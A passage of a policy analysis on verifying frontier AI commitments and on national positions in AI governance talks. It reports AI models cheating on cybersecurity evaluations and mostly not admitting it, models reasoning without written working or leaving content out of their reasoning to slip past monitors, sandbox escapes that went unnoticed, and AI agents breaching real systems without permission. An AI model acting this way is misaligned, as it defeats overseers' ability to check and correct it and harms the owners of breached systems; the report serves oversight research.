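Even an up-to-date annex achieves little if a company can pass a milestone without anyone else finding out. By verification, negotiators mean checks by someone other than the party that made the promise. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that it is possible to constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways open to verification, reporting and independent audit. Some steps are much easier to check than others. For example, counting chips is simpler than judging whether a model might one day resist its developer.

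| Step | Who could do it | Access needed | Secrets they would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning of a training run | The developer gives notice, a national regulator checks it, and an international body keeps a register | Dates, size and place of the run; chip and power records | Spending and release plans |
| Testing the model | Developer, private evaluator or national institute | The model without its safeguards, computing power, full logs | Abilities of unreleased models |
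| Deciding whether it crossed a threshold | National regulator, on evaluators' evidence, with international review | Test results; internal data on the speed of research | Training methods |
| Confirming the safeguards | Private evaluator or national institute | Live systems, traffic counts, staff | Weaknesses an attacker could use |
| Learning of incidents | Developers, evaluators and victims report to regulators and an international body | Logs of what the model did | Customers' data, unrepaired flaws |

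### Learning that a large training run is under way

The easiest source of information is the developer, which could give the kind of advance notice that Belfield proposed. Officials also need a way to catch a developer that gives no notice, such as monitoring electricity use. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. A developer with 100,000 of these chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, but the grid operator would notice the draw of about 140 megawatts, which is as much as 100,000 American homes use.

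A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs a tenth as many chips as a run of 10²⁶ and would draw 14 megawatts, which is normal for a data centre. Electricity records therefore work well for detecting runs at the American threshold but badly at the lower European one. A developer could also make the larger run harder to detect by spreading it over ten months at the smaller site.

Advance notice would also cover models that never go on sale. Anthropic disclosed one in its August 2026 risk report, called Model 2, that it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

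Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company can't share publicly. An international register could work with only the developer's name, the start date and a compute range, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Testing the model

Testers need access to the model without its safeguards to find out what it could do for someone who had bypassed them. They also need a lot of computing power. If the 100-million-token budget in the proposed cyber floor applies to each attempt, 50 attempts could use 5 billion tokens.

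Testers also need complete logs, because a final score alone doesn't show whether a model cheated or held back. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, while holding back makes it look less capable. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put five leading models through 475 test runs each and caught all five cheating, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When the testers asked, the models admitted doing wrong less than half the time.

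Private evaluators have recently gained much better access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic plans two lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, is in the lowest tier.

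OpenAI signed up four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. OpenAI may remove confidential evidence from the assessors' reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. The restriction on interviews matters most for an if-then commitment. An engineer may be the only person who knows that a test was cut short, and the company's attestation is weak evidence if the company itself cut the test short.

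The companies also choose their evaluators, and Reuters reports that experts doubt the evaluators' independence for this reason. A regulator could assign evaluators from an accredited list and pay them from a levy on developers. METR has already shown that one evaluator can cover several rivals. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all during the same month. METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

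An evaluator that works for every leading company is a tempting target for spies. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and ran up a large bill. It also reported that in May other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. An international laboratory with staff from dozens of states would be even harder to secure. National institutes are probably better places to run the most sensitive tests, partly because they can use classified knowledge about weapons that their governments would never share abroad. An international body could accredit those institutes and compare their methods.

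### Joint tests by national institutes

A government may be reluctant to find that its own country's leading company has crossed a threshold, so other governments will want a second opinion. The international network of AI institutes that leaders agreed on at Seoul has practised testing together three times:

- In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages.
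- In early 2025 Singapore led an exercise with Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks.
- Later in 2025 the network turned to AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on hacking.

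In the second exercise, safeguards held up better in some languages than in others. AI graders also varied in reliability when the institutes compared them with human reviewers. In the third, the participants focused more on how to run such tests than on the scores. The exercises therefore give little evidence of how often two countries would reach opposite verdicts on the same dangerous ability, a question that would arise under a treaty.

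Institutes will sometimes disagree even when they use identical methods. If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, an institute that runs 50 attempts has an 8% chance of seeing no successes, so two institutes testing the model separately would contradict each other about one time in seven. Pooling their 100 attempts would cut the chance of missing the ability to 0.6%. A treaty should therefore require institutes to combine their results, and not let a state pick whichever verdict suits it.

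Cooperation has since continued in smaller groups. In May 2026, AISI agreed to share research findings and good practice in evaluation with its Australian counterpart, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI. China was not a founding member of the network, so the network's exercises provide only limited evidence about testing between rivals.

### Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold

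In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold, which can happen while the risk is still low.

The delay is more worrying than the disagreement. METR's verdict came 113 days after the date it concerned. At the faster of the UN panel's two rates, the length of task that AI can handle nearly doubles in that time. A regulator who waited for an outside verdict before applying any duties would have been regulating outdated models. It would be safer to apply the lighter duties as soon as a qualified evaluator finds it plausible that a model has crossed a milestone, and to lift them if further evidence shows that it hasn't.

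Outsiders also struggle to check the evaluator. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress there had roughly doubled in speed. It also reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, so another expert might have interpreted it differently.

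Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. That is a real danger and a reason not to publish the details, but a regulator bound to secrecy could still read the unredacted version. Other states could receive the conclusion, the evaluator's confidence in it and a list of the kinds of evidence withheld.

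In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes the deeper objection that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because companies don't make structured claims about loss of control that an auditor could confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on alignment tests may only have learned to do well on them. If Cotra is right, an auditor's signature would lend authority to a personal judgement.

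Cotra's objection is right about loss of control, but it is weaker for hacking, where a test produces a count of completed attacks, and weaker still for rules about process, the subject of Martin and Kelly's claim. An auditor can confirm that a company waited 60 days, made 50 attempts or kept a model away from its research staff. A company could obey every such rule and still have a dangerous model, but these checks allow states to see whether everyone is taking the same precautions.

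### Confirming that the safeguards work

A safeguard can pass outside tests even if it isn't running for some users. Anthropic uses automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon, and first deployed models with them in May 2025. The Next Web, citing the company's own risk report, reported that from then until April 2026 the filters did not run on about 133 million conversations with contractors. Contractors are presumably less dangerous than anonymous customers, because the company knows who they are. But an outside team attacking the public product during those eleven months would have found the filters working and could have approved them.

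An auditor could look for this kind of gap by comparing the number of conversations a model had with the number that went through the filter. If a company reported 500 million conversations and 367 million filtered ones, the auditor would ask about the other 133 million. The auditor would not need to see what customers wrote, so a company would find it hard to refuse the check on privacy grounds.

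METR's October 2026 paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, before the wider access began, so the paper shows how much an outsider can assess from documents alone. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

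The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that a higher risk would have been detected. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If risk is low because models are limited, it will rise as they improve unless safeguards improve too, so a regulator should let the finding expire when the next model arrives.

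The other internal safeguards depend most on monitoring, which is getting harder. Companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions, written reasoning or both. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from this and other evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported, based on AISI's pre-release tests, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

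*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could solve, without writing down any working, problems that would take a strong student in mathematics competitions about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads written reasoning would have nothing to read when a model works this way. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when testers told them to, though they had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

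In another experiment, AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, enclosed environments that restrict what a model can reach, while the monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. For a newer model, whose developer AISI didn't name, the figure was 32%.

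Mythos 5.2 refused to try to escape in 64% of runs, and the 45% applies only to the rest, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safety protections turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

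A monitor that misses 45% of attempts can't reliably stop a model from escaping its sandbox, but it is likely to catch a model that tries repeatedly. If a model made five separate attempts, each with a 45% chance of going unnoticed, the monitor would catch at least one of them 98% of the time, though the model might already have escaped by then. A requirement for monitoring should therefore specify the share of attempts a monitor must catch, the kind of sandbox and whether refusals count. AISI's figures could also provide the measurement that OpenAI's first proposed limit, based on monitorability, still lacks.

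### Learning of incidents

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For an incident-reporting rule to have worked here, it would have needed to specify what counts as an incident, how soon it must be reported and to whom.

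The definition should cover any case in which an AI agent enters someone else's system without permission. A definition that depends on death or injury, as parts of the California and New York laws do, would probably leave out a breach like this one. The broader definition would produce many trivial reports, so developers could file a full account only when the system held personal, financial or safety records, and send a monthly count of the other cases.

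A deadline for reporting incidents can pass before anyone knows that something has happened if it runs from the incident itself, but if it runs from discovery, a company that doesn't look for incidents never has to report any. Discovery can come months after the incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, and disclosed them in July. The search missed the fourth, which dated from January, and staff came across it in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

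Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an initial scan to pick out 9.2 million for its model Claude to review, and found no other incidents as serious. So a rule could require developers to search their logs every month or so, and to report within 72 hours of finding good evidence of a breach. Outside access can also help developers find incidents themselves, as in August, when Anthropic found the fourth case while preparing to share its records.

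The Medicare case is clearest about who should receive a report. Reports under California's law go to a state emergency office, and those under the EU Code go to the AI Office in Brussels. Neither rule requires a developer to inform the Australian government. The first report should go to the government of the country where the affected system is, with copies to the developer's home regulator and to an international body that could warn others. The United States and China would need to settle the same three things for a channel between them.

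Both developers and evaluators should report incidents. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, after a misconfiguration left a supposedly closed simulation connected to the internet. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) mentions an incident during the institute's own testing. If only developers had to report, an evaluator that noticed a breach first might stay silent for fear of losing its contract.

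### Verification between states that distrust each other

The checks so far rely on a government that lets outsiders in, or at least acts honestly on what its own institute finds. A rival government may do neither. Model weights are much easier to hide than uranium. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Most proposals for verification between rivals therefore focus on the chips, which are expensive, come from few factories and need a lot of power. Fist and colleagues want the United States to speed up the development of this technology so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements at all.

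| Method | What it can show | What it can't show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and location checks | Who bought a chip and roughly where it is | What it is computing, or who rents it from abroad | Sales records exist; location software exists but is optional |
| Satellite images and power data | That a large data centre exists, and its approximate size | What runs inside; small or scattered sites | In use now |
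| Inspectors and instruments on site | Whether power use and network traffic fit the owner's declaration | What a model can do | Parts exist, but no AI treaty uses them |
| Devices built into chips | That a chip ran the declared work or stayed within a limit | Whether the model is dangerous; anything on chips without the device | Designs and early prototypes |

A location check measures how quickly a chip responds to a signal. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had built such software by the end of 2025 and let customers decide whether to install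 it.

A bigger problem with registers is that chips are already missing from them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That many chips of the kind described above, gathered in one place, could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks.

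Satellites would have a fair chance of spotting that place. Epoch AI already estimates the capacity of the largest data centres from satellite images and building permits, and governments have better cameras. But an image of a cooling plant doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Instruments inside the building could help, since chips that train a model together usually exchange far more data than chips that serve separate customers. This distinction is becoming less clear because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time producing answers, as it does for customers.

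In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check the training done on AI chips. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was training. Inspectors would pick chips at random, and the owner would have to produce a training record that matched their snapshots. The inspectors could then rerun parts of the recorded training. If 1% of the chips in a data centre were doing secret work, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% were, the chance would fall to 26%. That may be good enough, because 0.1% of a centre with 100,000 chips is 100 chips, which would need almost eight years to reach even 10²⁵ FLOP.

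The method would show inspectors how the owner trains its models, which is what companies and governments most want to keep secret. A device built into the chip could avoid this by checking the record internally and reporting only whether the owner had kept to the rules. Aarne and Petrie's flexible hardware guarantees would also prevent the chip from being used to break the rules. Both sides would have to trust the device, though, and each would suspect the country that made it of building in a back door. Engineers from both sides would need to examine the design and take apart a random sample of finished chips.

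Even a trusted device would take years to spread. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip carried the device, chips without it would still provide an eighth of the total after three years. If 10 million of these older chips remained, a state could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days by diverting only 1% of them. Inspectors would therefore have to keep counting older chips until they wore out.

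## Where national priorities differ

Whether a government would let inspectors examine its AI chips depends on what it wants from AI. The United States wants to keep its lead, while China wants to catch up and suspects that proposed limits are meant to hold it back. The EU wants every company that sells in its market to follow the same law, and many poorer countries want the computers and trained people they need to use AI and test it for themselves.

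### The United States

President Trump set out the American position in Executive Order 14409, published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He argues that the United States leads in AI because of its talented industry and because his government refuses to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". He accepts that advanced models create new security problems, but wants to handle them by working with companies and strengthening cyber defences. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using. On this view, a rule that slowed American companies would make the country less safe.

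The order does provide for a capability threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can volunteer a model for assessment and then give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

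Other governments can't adopt a US threshold that is kept secret. If Britain's AISI found that a model completed a network attack in 30% of attempts, it would not know whether the US would treat that model as covered. Secrecy has a purpose, since a published test could show attackers what to work on and developers what to train for. But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government has also withheld the rules of the voluntary review framework that followed a White House meeting in August, and that smaller developers are unhappy about it.

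On 29 September, Trump and senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It has four layers, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
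2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories accept that it may make sense to make the steps law later. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation and raises the possibility that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce it. The commission polices deceptive business practices, so it might be able to act against a company that advertised audits and then skipped them.

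The companies have since accepted deadlines. TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian report on a White House statement, says they will set up the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to agree on minimum standards for those controls through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, by 31 January 2027. If the standards are precise enough for an outsider to test compliance, the six companies would have something like a shared minimum without a treaty. But the accord sets no capability level at which a company must do more, and the only consequence it names for failing an audit is having to fix the problem.

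After meeting President Xi Jinping in September, Trump rejected slowing AI development, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said he did not want to open the technology up to China.

American diplomacy concentrates on supply. Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, brings together countries that want secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. At that summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, refers to entrepreneurship, innovation and "mutual prosperity". A government can therefore be a close American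 partner on AI without having promised to test AI systems.

### China

In Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), a spokesman for China's foreign ministry called for a fair and reasonable system of global governance centred on the UN, so that AI's development benefits people widely. He also said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States.

China regulates AI services at home more directly than Washington does. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the China-based World Internet Conference, lists rules on generative AI services, labelling of AI-made content and chatbots that imitate people, as well as guidance from May 2026 on AI agents. These rules arguably bind companies more tightly than a voluntary American framework, but they deal mainly with content and consumer services, and China still handles most frontier dangers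 through guidance.

China's main international project is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. Its purposes include beneficial, safe and fair AI development. According to Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, a statement by the chair of the accompanying conference called for technical monitoring, early warning, emergency response and international ways of managing a crisis. That language leaves room for common safety rules, but a chair's statement doesn't bind the signatories.

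Chinese officials describe WAICO as a way to help countries build their own AI and narrow an "intelligence gap", rather than as an exclusive club. In Tanner and colleagues' summary of a July meeting, experts noted that no Western countries and few African ones had taken part, and some thought the launch showed more display than commitment. They also thought Chinese companies had done more to improve other countries' AI abilities by releasing open models than the government had through diplomacy.

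China has said less than the United States about slowing AI development. The foreign ministry's September statement neither accepts nor rejects a slower pace, but earlier talks suggest Beijing would be suspicious of the idea. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). They have some grounds for this, because a country that is behind and can't freely buy the best chips would give up its chance to catch up if it agreed to slow down.

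### The European Union and Britain

Among the large powers, only the EU has a binding law aimed at the most capable models. At the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July, the Commission's Roberto Viola asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. A European official would argue that companies must already meet safety rules to sell cars and medicines in the single market, and that countries that compete by loosening their rules all end up less safe.

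The 16-month delay to some duties in the AI Act weakens that argument less than it might seem, because the delay applies to high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Still, the delay gives other governments a reason to wonder whether Europe would keep to a strict agreement that became expensive.

Britain wants an international agreement on AI before it passes a domestic law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to establish common standards, while members of parliament press for stronger domestic oversight. Critics could ask why other countries should accept rules that Britain has not imposed on itself. Ministers could answer that most frontier developers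 are based elsewhere, although Google DeepMind is in London.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave his reasons to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He cited a letter in which AISI said that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, while stressing how uncertain this was. The institute also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham added that Britain had faced more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

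IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* sets out the four parts of Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact": people stay in control of AI, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts assess how companies manage the risks, and the public benefits. AISI is due to propose technical standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami this month, but leaders would not adopt the compact until their Manchester summit on 27–28 November 2027. At the UN panel's rates, the length of software tasks AI can handle would grow roughly three to eight times in the year until then. Burnham accepts that the work can't wait that long.

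Britain also depends on the United States, the country most opposed to its plan. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Burnham used his first UN speech, in September, to announce both an AI defence partnership with the United States and a push for global rules that Trump rejects. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico report, quotes a senior figure who thinks Britain needs something like a coalition of the willing. According to the site, Burnham is expected to make no substantive move on his plans in Miami, where he takes over the G20 presidency, and to begin private talks instead.

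### India and the middle powers

Most of the countries that endorsed the Norwegian-Finnish call in September host no leading developer. They still bear some of the risk. For example, an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare portal. Common rules are one of the few ways these countries could influence what happens inside American and Chinese companies.

They also need those companies' products. At the July meeting, experts said that many members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance about access to American models after the US government delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Some businesses were turning to Chinese models when American ones were harder to get or cost too much. A middle power that pushes hard for inspections therefore risks annoying its supplier. Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan have joined Pax Silica and also endorsed the September call. The two are compatible,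 since one is about supply and the other about safety, but belonging to Pax Silica would make it awkward for these countries to join a bloc that excluded the United States.

Other countries did not join the call at its launch but have their own rules. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and Japan has a law to promote AI along with guidelines for businesses. Counting signatures therefore underestimates how many governments are prepared to regulate.

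India's position is harder to determine. In June it took part as a partner country in the G7 summit in France, where the AI discussions covered supply chains, infrastructure and sharing incident reports. It did not endorse the September call at its launch, and its own summit in February focused mainly on adoption and access. An Indian official might say that a country with more than a billion people to serve can't let the current leaders in AI decide how fast everyone else may advance. That would put India closer to the developing countries than to Europe, but it is unclear from its record so far what testing or inspection it would accept.

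### Developing countries and unequal capacity

The UN's consultation before the Geneva dialogue drew more than 1,500 submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with computers, skills and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

The ranking suggests that many governments would find a treaty consisting only of duties on frontier models irrelevant to their priorities. The governments that replied included rich ones, so the ranking doesn't reflect the views of developing countries alone. Putting capacity first also doesn't mean opposing safety, since a health ministry without anyone who can test a medical chatbot has both a safety problem and a capacity problem.

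The distribution of computing power helps explain why national priorities differ. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. That leaves about a tenth for the other 191 UN members, an average of about 0.05% each. Much of that tenth is probably in Europe, Japan and the Gulf, so many countries have almost none. The UN panel argues that the divide is also about who can influence how AI develops, and access to a finished product doesn't change that. A minister from a poorer country could reasonably suspect that strict rules written now would preserve this imbalance.

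Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh tried to measure how well prepared countries are to govern frontier AI. They rated 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to August 2026. The table gives some of the results.

| Arrangement | Countries where it is relatively stable, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting standards and updating them | 16 |
| Spotting and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies and shared evaluation methods | 14 |
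| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 |
| Warning other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Controlling what deployed AI is permitted to do | 5 |

High-income countries were better prepared overall. Upper-middle-income countries and the poorest group were about equally prepared, but the poorest group contained only three countries, so its results are weak evidence about other poor countries. The researchers warn against using the results as a ranking. Public documents also can't show whether an office that exists on paper does its job.

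The low figure for warnings between countries matters most for an international scheme, because both the sending and receiving countries need arrangements for handling them. The 24 countries form 276 pairs. If only seven countries have stable arrangements, both sides have them in 21 pairs, or about 8%. Even if all the governments agreed to report incidents to one another, most would still lack a working office to send or receive the reports.

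### The talks between the United States and China

The current talks grew out of an earlier attempt that went badly. After Biden and Xi met in California in 2023, an American delegation travelled to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese side treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. The two governments still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

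Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue, but they showed little interest until the spring of 2026. The unusual hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model then alarmed the U.S. and Chinese governments, and officials began quietly discussing an emergency channel before Trump's visit to China in May.

Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI alongside trade in New York on 20 September. Xinhua's account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Underlying disputes remained, and JawaPos' *AS dan Tiongkok Siapkan Jalur Peringatan AI untuk Cegah Krisis* (2026) mentions American limits on chip sales and the charge that Chinese developers copy American models through distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on a more advanced model's answers. China calls the charge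 baseless and says distillation is standard practice.

At their Washington summit later that week, Trump and Xi approved a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that neither government had explained which incidents would qualify or what each would tell the other. The two governments also use different names for the dialogue. The White House calls it a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI.

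In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo proposes using the channel to send a notification whenever an autonomous agent from one country gets into the other's systems without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a narrower focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's version would produce many more messages, but it would cover cases like the Hugging Face breach, where nobody was hurt.

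Triolo also thinks both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Neither seems ready, since the clearest American reporting duties are in state law and China's emergency guidelines barely mention frontier risks. If an American company's AI agent entered a Chinese power network and the company waited four days to tell Washington, American officials would have nothing to report through the channel while Beijing was deciding whether it was under attack.

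Bessent described a wider agenda in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, reported on 11 November. According to Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The exchange would not commit either side to using these practices, but it would still be useful, because two countries that run different tests can't tell whether they are worried about the same thing.

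The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons.

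Nobody has published such an agreement, and VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions it. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The safest reading is that both presidents support human control in general and only the American side has claimed anything more.

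The wording also doesn't specify how much human involvement is required. Suppose an AI system proposes 500 targets. A commander could approve the whole list with one signature, or spend a minute on each target, which would take more than eight hours. Both would count as human involvement, but armies want AI largely because it is fast, so they will be tempted to approve the whole list at once. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

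It isn't clear whether officials held the separate session of the AI dialogue that both governments had planned for November, or whether the presidents' meeting took its place. By early December neither side appeared to have announced another round. Trump and Xi have said they will meet again at the G20 in Miami. Chan told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to allow AI safety talks, but that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, The Straits Times).

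### Four kinds of difference

Governments disagree about how likely the dangers are. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" to watch. Less than two weeks later, Burnham told parliament that the world was nearing a tipping point. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh treat crime, false information and attacks on critical systems as the most pressing risks, and catastrophic risks as serious but poorly understood. Evidence can change governments' views, as when a single model, Mythos, led Washington to resume talks it had dropped. Experts at the July meeting disagreed over whether Chinese policymakers would need proof of human-level AI before they took catastrophic risks seriously, or had already begun to do so because of recent models.

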